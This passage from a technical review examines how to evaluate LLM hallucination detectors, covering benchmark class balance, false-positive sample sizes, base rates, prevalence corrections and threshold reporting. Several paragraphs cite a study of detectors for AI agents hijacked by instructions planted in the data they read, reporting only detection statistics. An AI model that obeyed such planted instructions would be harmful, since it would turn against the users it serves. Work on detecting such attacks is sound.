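Mickus and colleagues also tested ten models as judges in the four languages. The judges' F1 scores on human-written answers correlated with their scores on answers from each of the five models at 0.71 to 0.92. The average correlation, 0.81, is higher than the average between any one of the five models and the others, which supports using human-written errors to compare detectors across models.

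The SHROOM-Visions competition repeated the comparison with many more detectors. Vázquez and colleagues ranked the entries separately on random, judge-balanced and human-written answers, once by intersection-over-union and once by a score that also requires the right type of error. The table gives the share of clean answers in each group and the correlation between rankings on random and human-written answers.

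| Language | Clean, random | Clean, judge-balanced | Clean, human-written | Rank correlation, overlap | Rank correlation, with error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29.6% | 16.2% | 1.3% | 0.828 | 0.684 |
| French | 32.8% | 15.7% | 3.0% | 0.840 | 0.801 |
| Italian | 31.3% | 16.5% | 2.5% | 0.910 | 0.847 |
| Chinese | 48.0% | 26.4% | 4.8% | 0.734 | 0.575 |

Across all languages and scores, the correlation between these two rankings ranges from 0.575 to 0.910. The rankings are therefore broadly similar, but an individual detector's position can change a lot. On the Chinese error-type score, the team TÜRKSAT came second with human-written answers but tied for 14th of 21 entries with random ones. Its score with random answers was 0.487, barely above the 0.480 that a detector would get by marking nothing. If it averaged between 0.3 and 0.5 on the hallucinated answers, it must have left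 only about 47% to 69% of the clean answers unmarked.

Some of the change in rankings is noise, since each group has only 350 to 490 answers per language. But noise probably does not explain most of it, because rankings on human-written and judge-balanced answers had correlations of 0.861 to 0.973 with groups of about the same size. The larger share of clean answers in the random group is a likely cause, particularly in Chinese, although the random answers also contain different errors.

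The human-written group cannot be used to measure false alarms because its writers put a mistake in every answer. Of the 1,600 answers, 46 count as "clean" only because the annotators marked nothing in them. Many of these presumably contain mistakes that the annotators missed or did not accept, and a detector that found those mistakes would lose points.

Combining the groups also creates a shortcut. In the English test set, a detector that could only recognise human writing would detect hallucinated answers with an AUROC of about 0.68. The organisers kept human-written answers out of the training data, so competitors had little chance to learn this shortcut. A better design would have the same people also write clean answers, following the same style instructions.

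### Automatic balance: FHSumBench

In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to get balanced classes without new human labels. They built FHSumBench as a more balanced alternative to M-XSum, in which 92% of the samples are false hallucinations. They started with summaries that earlier annotators had judged correct, picked out a name in each, and looked it up in Wikidata. Adding the correct description gave a true statement that the source did not support, while adding a random description gave a false one.

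In one example from the benchmark, a news summary mentions a hospital in Belfast. One version adds that Belfast is "a city of the United Kingdom" and another that it is "a city in America". The benchmark has 1,336 summaries, with 31% to 37% in each of three classes: clean, true but unsupported, and false. About two-thirds of the summaries therefore count as hallucinated if the source must support every claim, but only about one-third if the claims only have to be true.

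The two kinds of added description match each other well because they have the same position and similar form. The clean summaries match neither kind because they have no added description, so a trained detector could learn to flag any description that follows a name without checking it against the source. Builders could prevent this by adding descriptions that the source supports to some of the clean summaries.

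The non-hallucinated class may also contain mislabeled answers. For one of the two starting datasets, Qi and colleagues deleted the false parts of summaries and treated the rest as correct. If any true but unsupported statements remained, those summaries would count as hallucinated under the benchmark's definition.

These faults do not make the benchmark easy for models that were not trained on it. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.46, averaged over the three classes, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. A benchmark can therefore have shortcuts even if its classes are balanced and models score low on it.

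### How many clean answers are needed

The number of clean answers depends on how precisely a team needs to know the false-positive rate. To estimate a rate FPR to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the usual approximation is:

number of clean answers = 1.96² · FPR(1 − FPR) / d²

For a rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456. Higher rates and narrower margins need more:

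| Expected false-positive rate | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 456 | 1,825 |
| 10% | 864 | 3,457 |
| 20% | 1,537 | 6,147 |

Sometimes a team needs only an upper limit on a detector's false-alarm rate. If the detector raises no false alarms on 300 clean answers, its true false-alarm rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, because a detector with a 1% rate would get through all 300 without a false alarm only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This limit is one-sided; the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be 1.2%. If the detector raises one false alarm, the team needs 473 clean answers to establish the same limit.

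A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 300 answers. Because a good detector can easily fail such a test, a team should plan for more than the minimum number of answers.

These numbers apply to each group that a team reports separately. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 5% for one type of hard clean answer, the team needs at least 59 examples with no false alarms, or 354 for all six types in the earlier table.

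The formulas also assume that answers are independent, but a detector that wrongly flags one answer to a question is more likely to flag the others. With m clean answers per question and a correlation of r between the detector's errors on them, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For three answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so the number needed rises from 456 to 912, which takes 304 questions. When Valjakka and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their annotators' agreement, they accounted for the dependence between answers to the same question by resampling whole questions with all their answers.

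Detectors are also hard to compare when one class is small. *Confidently Wrong* compares a probe with the best simpler signal on answers that a model gave consistently, but only 44 to 74 of these were wrong. Two of the three confidence intervals for the difference included zero. Having too few non-hallucinated answers would cause the same problem.

The number of answers that must be labelled depends on how often the model hallucinates. Finding 456 non-hallucinated answers by random sampling takes about 480 labels if 5% of answers are hallucinated, but about 4,560 if 90% are.

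### Why builders must record sampling probabilities

Enrichment makes some answers more likely to be selected than others. Builders should record each answer's probability of selection, because the false-positive rate can depend heavily on it.

Suppose a team has 10,000 answers, and a screening model considers 1,000 of them suspicious. The team labels 500 suspicious answers and 500 others, then runs its detector on them:

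| Group | Chance of selection | Clean answers labelled | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1 in 2 | 200 | 60 |
| Others | 1 in 18 | 490 | 10 |

Counting the labelled answers equally gives 70 false alarms among 690 clean answers, or 10.1%. But each suspicious answer represents two in the full collection, and each of the others represents 18. The full collection therefore has about 300 false alarms among 9,220 clean answers, or 3.3%. Readers can't calculate the lower figure from the published labels unless they also know each answer's chance of being selected.

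The same applies to matched pairs. In the bridge example, the model gave 14 clean answers and six hallucinated ones. A benchmark that keeps only one of each omits the model's 30% error rate on that question.

Weighting cannot account for answers that had no chance of selection, such as those that TRIVIA+'s word-overlap filter excluded. When organisers pick answers by hand, as they did for Mu-SHROOM, the selection probabilities are unknown. Labelling a small random sample from the full collection alongside the enriched set avoids both problems.

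## How often models hallucinate in use and what that does to a detector's alarms

The fraction of a detector's alarms that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of answers that are hallucinated in the setting where the detector is used. Published hallucination rates range from under 1% to about 60%, partly because they measure different things.

### Measured rates

For ordinary conversation, the most direct figure comes from Ren and colleagues, whose annotators found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 real answers. The answers came from 25 models between April and August 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. Ren and colleagues also narrowed the sample by keeping only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, dropping topics dominated by stories or code, and picking the conversations nearest the centre of each topic cluster, which left little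 room for unusual questions.

The rate varied a lot by topic. It was 60% for maths and for dates and calendars, and 42% for questions about AI. The overall rate also depends on a broad definition of hallucination, since 85 of the 251 hallucinated answers conflicted with the user's request rather than with the facts. In one, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described what amphetamine is, which many companies would consider a good answer. Without these 85 answers, the overall rate would be 21%.

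ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, estimated rates for 11 open models with up to nine billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote about 51,000 questions from Wikipedia articles in 30 languages, the models answered them, and a trained detector marked the hallucinated tokens. After a correction for the detector's errors, the models' average rates were between 7% and 12% of tokens.

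Answers based on a supplied source can also have high hallucination rates. Huang and Lane count 3.0% of the words as hallucinated in RAGTruth's summaries, which were written by models from 2023 and earlier, and perhaps 23% of the summaries contain a hallucination. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) compared five designs of a chatbot that answers questions about Indian consumer law from retrieved legal documents. The paper's own detector found hallucinations in 47% to 63% of simulated conversations, depending on the design. All five rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, so each design probably had 30 conversations, and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest rate would run from 30% to 64%.

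Rates for stronger models come mostly from their developers. Aigazine reports two results from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025. On prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 Thinking got about 0.8% of its claims wrong, and 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives a rate of 10.9% for the same model and a lower rate with web browsing. The 5.8% rate was most likely measured with browsing and the 10.9% rate without it.

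| Task and models | Unit | Hallucination rate | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, 25 models from 2023 | Answer | 31.4% | Ren and colleagues |
| The same conversations | Two-answer conversation | 40.8% | Ren and colleagues |
| Wikipedia questions in 30 languages, 11 small open models | Token | 7% to 12% | ul Islam and colleagues |
| Legal advice with retrieved sources, Llama-3.1-8B | Simulated conversation | 47% to 63% | Anaokar and colleagues |
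| ChatGPT-like prompts, GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claim | 0.8% | Aigazine |
| The same prompts and model | Answer with a major error | 5.8% | Aigazine |

### Why these rates cannot be compared

The share of tokens or claims that are hallucinated does not determine the share of answers that contain a hallucination. If 10% of tokens are hallucinated, one answer in ten could be entirely hallucinated, or every answer could have a tenth of its tokens hallucinated. A detector that classifies whole answers would face a base rate of 10% in the first case and 100% in the second.

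GPT-5.2's error rate per answer is about seven times its rate per claim, again because an answer with several claims has several chances to be wrong. The answers must therefore have averaged at least about seven claims each. The choice of unit also changes how large an improvement looks. GPT-5.1 Thinking had error rates of 1.5% per claim and 8.8% per answer, and GPT-5.2 cut the first by 47% and the second by 34%.

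Errors tend to cluster, which makes it harder to convert a hallucination rate from one unit to another, such as from answers to conversations. In Ren and colleagues' data, 31.4% of answers were hallucinated, and 40.8% of the two-answer conversations contained at least one hallucination. If errors were independent, that share would be 53%. It is lower because 88 conversations had two hallucinated answers, compared with the roughly 39 expected under independence.

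Some tests use questions on which models are likely to fail. The contents pages of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, each list one hallucination test, on cases that users had flagged. Such cases help check whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but a rate measured on them can't be used to estimate the rate in the much larger number of conversations that nobody flagged. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

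Developers sometimes publish only relative changes in hallucination rates. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. That could be a fall from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%. The same detector would have very different precision in the two cases.

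Models may also decline to answer in Anthropic's factual tests, which complicates the scores. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of these tests, describes three benchmarks without web search, including one of difficult questions written by people. The main score is correct answers minus incorrect ones. A net score of 40 out of 100 could come from 70 right and 30 wrong answers, or from 40 right answers and 60 admissions of uncertainty. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on such questions and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was only slightly lower, so that score alone would not reveal the rise in hallucinations.

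Two rates of wrong answers can have different denominators. The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures how often a model answers incorrectly instead of refusing or admitting ignorance. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the benchmark's accuracy measure but only 15th on this measure. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 60 wrong and declines 40. It gave wrong answers to 60% of the 100 questions it didn't get right, but to only 6% of all 1,000. A detector's user needs the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, measured on the user's own questions.

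### What a 5% base rate does to alarms

GPT-5.2's rate of 5.8% makes 5% a plausible base rate for a strong model with web access. At 5%, 50 of every 1,000 answers are hallucinated. The detector that flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 20% of clean ones would flag 40 of those 50, but also 190 of the 950 clean answers. Only 40 of its 230 alarms, or 17%, would be correct.

The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, assuming that the detector's two rates stay the same:

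| Base rate | Alarms per 1,000 answers | Alarms that are right | Hallucinated answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (maths, Ren and colleagues) | 560 | 86% | 120 |
| 31.4% (all topics, Ren and colleagues) | 388 | 65% | 63 |
| 5.8% (GPT-5.2, Aigazine) | 235 | 20% | 12 |
| 5% | 230 | 17% | 10 |

A better model therefore makes each alarm less likely to be correct. Users get fewer wrong answers, but a reviewer who checks alarms will find errors much less often and may wrongly conclude that the detector has got worse. Alarms can also vary in reliability between topics within one product, so a reviewer who handles maths questions could find most alarms justified, while a colleague with easier questions finds almost none justified.

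Qwen-3-32B, a real detector, had a precision of 63% in Ren and colleagues' test. At a 5% base rate, its precision would fall to about 17%, like the invented detector's, if its true-positive and false-positive rates stayed the same.

A pass from the detector is more informative than an alarm. The detector passes 770 answers, of which ten are hallucinated, so a user who relies only on passed answers faces an error rate of 1.3% instead of 5%. This is worthwhile if false alarms cause little trouble, for example if each one only triggers a second search. It is much less attractive if every alarm blocks an answer or needs a lawyer's attention, because there are almost five false alarms for each error caught.

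Suppose 5% of answers are hallucinated and a detector catches 80% of them. For half of its alarms to be right, it can wrongly flag at most 4.2% of clean answers. For 90% to be right, it can wrongly flag at most about 0.5%.

### How false alarms add up over claims

Many detectors split an answer into claims, check each one, and flag the answer if any claim fails. A low false-positive rate per claim can then become a high one per answer. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of true claims, its errors are independent, and a clean answer has k claims, then:

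false-positive rate per answer = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

For 30 claims and a 2% rate, this is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

| False-positive rate per claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |

Keeping the false-alarm rate for a 30-claim answer down to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.17% per claim. A benchmark would need thousands of true claims to show that a detector's rate is that low.

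False alarms that accumulate across claims also inflate the detector's recall on whole answers. Suppose an answer has 30 claims, one of them false, and the detector catches 80% of false claims but also flags about 2% of true ones. It flags the answer 89% of the time, because it sometimes misses the false claim but flags a true one by mistake. A whole-answer benchmark would count those cases as successes, although the user would be told to distrust the wrong sentence. If 5% of such answers contain one false claim and the rest contain none, only about 9% of flagged answers contain a false claim.

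One remedy is to flag an answer only if the detector flags at least two of its claims. For answers with 30 claims, this cuts the false-positive rate from 45% to 12%, but the detector then catches only 38% of answers with a single false claim. Showing users the suspect claims instead of blocking whole answers avoids this trade-off, but most of the flags can still be wrong. At GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8% false claims, if a detector catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones, only about 24% of its flags would be correct.

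Assuming that false alarms are independent is pessimistic. A detector that misclassifies one sentence of an answer may well misclassify the next, so its false alarms probably cluster in fewer answers. If they always occurred together, only 2% of clean answers would be affected. The true figure for a given detector lies between 2% and the figure under independence, and the only good way to find it is to test the detector on whole answers of realistic length.

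### Two detectors on a legal chatbot

Anaokar and colleagues tested detectors on DetectorEval, a set of 115 conversations between legal experts and their basic consumer-law chatbot. The conversations averaged about seven turns and four hallucinations.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| HalluDetect, using Llama 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
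| HalluDetect, using GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

HHEM and LettuceDetect miss almost no hallucinations, but around 70% of their alarms are false. In one chat about a customer's complaint against a tattoo parlour, LettuceDetect flagged polite phrases and the chatbot's question about whether the customer had any evidence. These were not in the retrieved documents, but they made no claims that could be false. HalluDetect tries to avoid such alarms by retrieving twice as many documents, listing suspect statements, scoring each from 1 to 5 for severity, and dropping those that score below 4.

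The paper gives no baseline for a detector that flags every turn, but HHEM's scores allow an estimate of its maximum F1. With a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.98, at most about 28% of turns could be hallucinated, and that is only if HHEM flagged every clean turn. Flagging every turn would therefore give an F1 of at most about 0.44, compared with 0.43 for HHEM and 0.46 for LettuceDetect. These limits are approximate because Anaokar and colleagues averaged precision and recall over conversations.

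If only 20% of turns contained hallucinations, the baseline's F1 would fall to 0.33, and both detectors would clearly beat it. A prevalence of 28% seems somewhat more likely, because the conversations contained about 0.55 hallucinations per turn. Turns with hallucinations would then average two each, compared with 2.7 at a prevalence of 20%. LettuceDetect would be close to useless for this chatbot in either case, since it would have wrongly flagged about 86% of clean turns at a prevalence of 28% and about 55% at 20%.

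HalluDetect clearly outperforms its rivals, although the comparison probably favours it. The annotators used HalluDetect to help flag hallucinations, so errors that it missed were less likely to enter the labels. The rivals were also built to judge single answers, not conversations. HalluDetect's precision of 0.54 also depends on this chatbot's frequent errors. If the prevalence of hallucinations is between 20% and 28%, the GPT-4o-mini version's scores imply a false-positive rate of about 20% to 31%. At that rate, only 14% to 20% of the detector's alarms would be right on a chatbot that hallucinated in 5% of its turns.

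### Carrying precision from one setting to another

A detector's precision can be much lower in use than on a benchmark, because the cases it looks for may be rarer in use. For the financial detector that Huang and colleagues studied, average precision on the two sets where announcements were common gave a prediction of 0.955 for the third set, where they were rare, but the measured value was 0.183.

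The detector compared price moves over two minutes with a measure of variation per second, without adjusting for the difference in time. Because of this bug, it would fire on about 36% of windows in which prices moved at random. The bug could not show up in the first set, where all 140 windows contained an announcement and all 126 detections were therefore correct.

In the second set, the detector flagged 11 of the 36 windows without an announcement, a false-positive rate of 31%. Putting that rate and the set's true-positive rate of 68% into the precision formula predicts a precision of 21% for the third set, close to the actual 18%. With only 36 negatives, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 18% to 47%, but that range still predicts a precision between about 14% and 31%. The false-positive rate from a few dozen negatives was therefore enough to show that precision in the third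 set would be far below 95%.

In a simulation, Huang and colleagues compared the faulty detector with one that adjusted for time. Both thresholds looked strict, but the false-positive rate was 36% for the faulty detector and 0.27% for the adjusted one. When 2% of windows contained a real event, their precisions were 5% and 88%, respectively. If every window contained a real event, both would have a precision of 100%.

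These data don't involve language models, and a hallucination detector's rates may shift more between settings than a price detector's do. That would be another reason to distrust a precision figure from a benchmark, because the rates would change as well as the prevalence.

### Estimating the base rate from flags

A company can easily count how many answers its detector flags, but that share is not the base rate. The 80%/20% detector flags 23% of answers when 5% are hallucinated. A formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests corrects for this. The flag rate is a mixture of correct and false alarms:

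flag rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

Here π is the base rate. Solving for it gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the example, this is (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 5%.

The estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate when hallucinations are rare. If the true FPR is 0.18, the same 23% flag rate implies a base rate of 8%. If it is 0.22, the base rate is under 2%. If it is 0.24, the formula gives a negative number, which is a clear sign that the benchmark rates do not hold in use.

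Sampling error has a similar effect. If a team measures TPR on n₁ hallucinated answers and FPR on n₀ clean ones, and then counts flags on n answers in use, the standard error of the estimate is approximately:

SE = √[q(1 − q)/n + π²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − π)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀] / (TPR − FPR)

where q is the flag rate. With 10,000 answers in use and a benchmark of 500 hallucinated and 500 clean answers, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so an estimate of 5% has a 95% interval from roughly zero to 11%. The clean answers account for 94% of the variance. With 900 hallucinated answers and 100 clean ones, the standard error rises to 6.4 points, and the estimate is worthless. A mostly hallucinated benchmark is thus a poor basis for estimating the base rate, as well as for measuring false alarms.

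The formula is more useful for tracking changes over time. If the flag rate rises from 23% to 26% and the detector's two rates stay the same, the base rate has risen by 0.03 / 0.60, or five percentage points. A small error in the FPR hardly affects this estimate, because the error mostly cancels out.

Language models used as judges need the same correction. In Valjakka and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 under strict instructions flagged 99% of hallucinated answers and 76% of clean ones. Rogan–Gladen could correct the resulting overcount, but dividing by the 23-point gap between those rates multiplies any sampling error in the flag rate by more than four. Under the better instructions, the factor was about 1.4, so a good judge is still needed even when the correction is applied.

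Judges also produced some of the base rates quoted above. An AI model with web access graded GPT-5.2's answers and found errors in 0.8% of claims, a rate so low that very small grading errors could change it substantially. If the grader caught 80% of false claims and wrongly rejected 0.5% of true ones, the real rate would be about 0.4%. If it wrongly rejected 0.8% of true claims, all of the measured errors could be grading mistakes.

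### Correcting with precision instead

ul Islam and colleagues used a different correction for their multilingual rates:

estimated rate = flag rate × precision / recall

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds the missed hallucinations. The formula is exact if both figures describe the answers under study. But precision changes with prevalence, and ul Islam and colleagues measured it on a separate test set, for which GPT-4 had deliberately inserted errors into answers.

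Precision and recall both have true positives as the numerator, so precision divided by recall equals the number of hallucinations in the test set divided by the number of flags there. The correction multiplies the flag rate in use by this ratio, so it is accurate only if the ratio is the same in use as in the test set. On a balanced test set, the 80%/20% detector has a precision and a recall of 0.80, so the ratio is 1. When the true base rate in use is 5%, the detector flags 23% of outputs, and the corrected estimate is still 23%.

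The correction works in Anaokar and colleagues' data, where conditions are better. HalluDetect counted 0.82 hallucinations per turn in simulated conversations with the basic chatbot. If HalluDetect used Llama 3.1, multiplying that count by its precision and dividing by its recall gives 0.55, the same as the labelled rate in DetectorEval. Both rates are for the same chatbot, so prevalence was probably similar, though some of the agreement may be luck. For a redesigned chatbot that hallucinated less, the detector's precision would be lower and the corrected rate would still be too high.

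In the multilingual study, the correction also accounts for some of the differences between languages. Hebrew had the highest average hallucination rate, 16.8% of tokens, and Sindhi the lowest, 5.8%. The detector's recall on the Hebrew test set was 33%, so the correction multiplied its flags by about 2.5, compared with about 1.2 for Sindhi. Undoing the correction suggests that the detector flagged roughly 6.7% of Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of Sindhi tokens. Models may really hallucinate much more in Hebrew, but most of the gap depends on how well the errors GPT-4 inserted represent the errors models make themselves.

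ul Islam and colleagues defend their approach by showing that estimates based on GPT-4's labels and on human labels correlate at 0.83 over five languages and three models. This is less reassuring than it looks. Both estimates start from the same flags and multiply them by a constant for each language, so they were bound to be correlated. For Llama's German answers, the two methods gave 11.5% and 8.7%.

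The Rogan–Gladen correction would require the false-positive rate, which the paper does not report. The detector flagged about 11% of the tokens in those German answers, and its recall on human labels was 74%. With these figures, the hallucination rate would be 12.5% if the false-positive rate were 2%, and 4.6% if it were 8%. The range of 7% to 12% across models is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

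### Labelling a random sample

The most reliable way to find a base rate is to label a random sample of answers from actual use. If 5% of answers are hallucinated, 500 labels give a standard error of about one percentage point. Rogan–Gladen with 1,000 benchmark labels gives a standard error of 2.9 points, which a random sample of 56 answers could match. Rogan–Gladen makes more sense when a team already has a large set of clean answers and wants estimates for many models or languages.

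Prediction-powered inference combines a labelled random sample with the detector's output on many unlabelled answers. In its simplest form:

estimate = flag rate on all answers + (hallucinated share − flagged share) in the labelled sample

Suppose the detector flags 23% of 10,000 answers, and a team labels a random sample of 500 others. In that sample, 5% are hallucinated and the detector flags 22%. The estimated hallucination rate is 23% + 5% − 22%, or 6%. The method needs no true-positive or false-positive rate from a benchmark, because the team can measure how far the flag rate is from the true rate in the labelled sample. It mainly requires that the labelled answers come from the same use as the unlabelled ones.

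With a weak detector, the simple form gives a less precise estimate than the labels alone. For the 80%/20% detector at a 5% base rate, the difference between label and flag varies more from answer to answer than the label does, so the standard error with 500 labels is about 1.9 points instead of 1.0. A refined version weights the detector's output to minimise the variance. Here the best weight is about 0.16, which changes the estimate to 5% + 0.16 × (23% − 22%), or about 5.2%.

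With the best weight and a very large unlabelled set, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the Matthews correlation between flags and labels. This detector's correlation is 0.31, so the variance falls by only about 10%. A detector that caught 90% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones would have a correlation of 0.85 and cut the variance by 73%, so 500 labels would give the same variance as about 1,850 labels used alone.

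## How to test a detector for a given base rate

A test set does not need the same share of hallucinated answers as the product in which the detector will run. A team can measure the detector's true-positive rate (TPR, or recall) and false-positive rate (FPR) on any set with enough hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers, then calculate how the detector would perform at the expected base rate. Choosing the threshold and base rate before seeing the test results keeps the team from picking the values that make its detector look best.

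### Setting the requirement

The team first writes down what the detector is for, a plausible range of base rates and what would count as success. For example, a detector might flag a chatbot's answers for a reviewer, and the team might expect 2% to 10% of all answers to be hallucinated. It might then require at least half of the flagged answers to be hallucinations. A range is safer than a single figure because base rates vary by topic and estimates of them are rough.

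Rearranging the precision formula turns this requirement into a limit on false alarms. If b is the base rate and at least a share p of alarms must be right:

FPR ≤ TPR · b/(1 − b) · (1 − p)/p

When p is one half, the last factor is 1. With a recall of 0.80, the limit at a 5% base rate is 0.80 × 0.05/0.95 = 4.2%, as mentioned earlier. The limit is 1.6% at a 2% base rate and 8.9% at a 10% base rate.

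To be 95% confident of meeting the 4.2% limit, a team that tests a detector on 500 clean answers can accept at most 13 false alarms (2.6%).

Few detectors are likely to achieve this. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, a recall of 0.80 at that false-positive rate requires an AUROC of about 0.97. The highest AUROC that Li and colleagues report for RAGTruth, across four language models, is 0.84.

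### Fixing the threshold before the test

The team should choose the threshold on separate validation data. Chen and colleagues instead chose thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and their fine-tuned classifier by maximising F1 on the test set. They acknowledge that this can inflate the scores, but argue that the validation and test sets had different shares of hallucinated answers. That difference is a problem when tuning for F1, but a better solution is to measure TPR and FPR at each threshold on the validation set, put the intended base rate into the formulas, and choose the threshold from the results.

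Tuning thresholds on the test set also made the comparison uneven, because the language models that Chen and colleagues used as judges gave yes-or-no verdicts and had no threshold to tune. Despite this disadvantage, a judge had the highest F1 on TRIVIA+, so its lead is probably real.

A threshold may also miss its target recall on new data. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested programs that look for AI agents misled by instructions planted in the data they read. The method also applies to hallucination detectors. They set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, but one detector caught only 68% on test data. Part of the shortfall may come from setting the threshold on training examples, which a detector usually scores better than new ones. Held-out validation data would avoid that, but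 the team should still report the recall it achieved rather than its target.

### Reporting the two rates

The most important figures to report are the number of hallucinated answers caught and the number of clean answers wrongly flagged, each with its total and a confidence interval for the resulting rate. Chen and colleagues' scores imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, caught 184 of 224 hallucinated answers in TRIVIA+ and wrongly flagged 122 of 421 clean ones. Its TPR is therefore 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%), and its FPR is 29% (25% to 33%).

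Those rates give the judge's precision at any base rate, provided the kinds of answers stay the same:

| Base rate | Alarms per 1,000 answers | Correct alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 300 | 16 | 5% |
| 5% | 316 | 41 | 13% |
| 10% | 343 | 82 | 24% |
| 20% | 396 | 164 | 41% |

On TRIVIA+, where 35% of the answers are hallucinated, the judge's precision was 60%. At a 5% base rate, its precision would be between about 11% and 15%, accounting only for uncertainty in the FPR, so it clearly could not meet the requirement that half of its alarms be right.

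An interval is especially important when a detector raises no false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector that flagged none of 825 negatives, which would give a precision of 100% at any base rate. But its true FPR could be as high as 0.4%, and at a 2% base rate its precision could then be as low as 77%.

The team should also report the false-positive rate separately for each kind of clean answer. Abbasi and colleagues found that one attack detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were designed to look suspicious. For hallucinations, a team would need to know how often refusals, paraphrases and surprising facts occur in use, then weight the false-positive rates by those frequencies.

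Trivial baselines belong in the same table as the detector's results. On RAGTruth's question-answering test, SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini had an F1 of 0.34, while flagging every answer would have scored about 0.30. SelfCheckGPT's precision, recall and accuracy imply that it wrongly flagged about 77% of clean answers. Without the baseline, a reader could mistake 0.34 for a weak but real result. A random scorer and a detector that uses only answer length are also worth including.

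### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

If the team can state the false-positive rate it will tolerate, the most direct score is recall at that rate. The team raises the threshold until the detector flags no more than, say, 4.2% of clean validation answers, then measures what fraction of the hallucinated answers in the test set it catches. This score does not depend on prevalence, so it stays the same under label shift.

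This score can make a detector look much worse than AUROC does. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.84 would catch only about 37% of hallucinated answers at an FPR of 4.2%.

A threshold chosen to limit false positives to 1% of 100 clean validation answers depends on the one or two that score highest, so another sample could give a very different threshold. The test therefore has to check the false-positive rate again on new clean answers.

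Some papers fix recall instead and report the false-positive rate when the detector catches 95% of hallucinated answers. At a 5% base rate, at least half of the alarms are right only if the false-positive rate is 5% or less. This measure suits a team that needs to catch most errors.

### Calibrated average precision

Ordinary average precision depends on the share of hallucinated answers in the test set. Calibrated average precision replaces that share with a chosen base rate b. Abbasi and colleagues use this measure and credit it to a 2020 paper by Siblini and colleagues. For thresholds numbered k, from the highest to the lowest:

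calibrated average precision = Σₖ (TPRₖ − TPRₖ₋₁) · b·TPRₖ / (b·TPRₖ + (1 − b)·FPRₖ)

The first factor is the recall gained by lowering the threshold one step, and the second is the precision at the lowered threshold when the base rate is b.

Suppose a detector ranks eight answers, from highest score to lowest, as H H C H C H C C, where H is hallucinated and C is clean. Lowering the threshold to each H in turn gives TPRs of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and FPRs of 0%, 0%, 25% and 50%. With a base rate b of 50%, the four precisions are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.67, and their average is 0.85. With b at 5%, they are 1, 1, 0.14 and 0.10, and their average is 0.56.

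If the first clean answer moved from third place to the top, calibrated average precision would fall from 0.85 to 0.65 at a 50% base rate, but from 0.56 to 0.09 at 5%. At low base rates, it depends heavily on the few highest-scoring clean answers, so its interval is often wide.

The measure also averages over levels of recall that a team may not care about. In Abbasi and colleagues' study, at a 2% attack rate, a simple classifier of agents' behaviour had a calibrated average precision of 0.152 and a prompted language model had 0.089. A random scorer would get about 0.02. But at thresholds where each caught nearly 80% of attacks, the language model's precision was 8.3% and the classifier's was 5.4%. The classifier was presumably better at the very top of the ranking and worse further down. A team that needs high recall should give more weight to precision at its own threshold.

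### Thresholds based on costs

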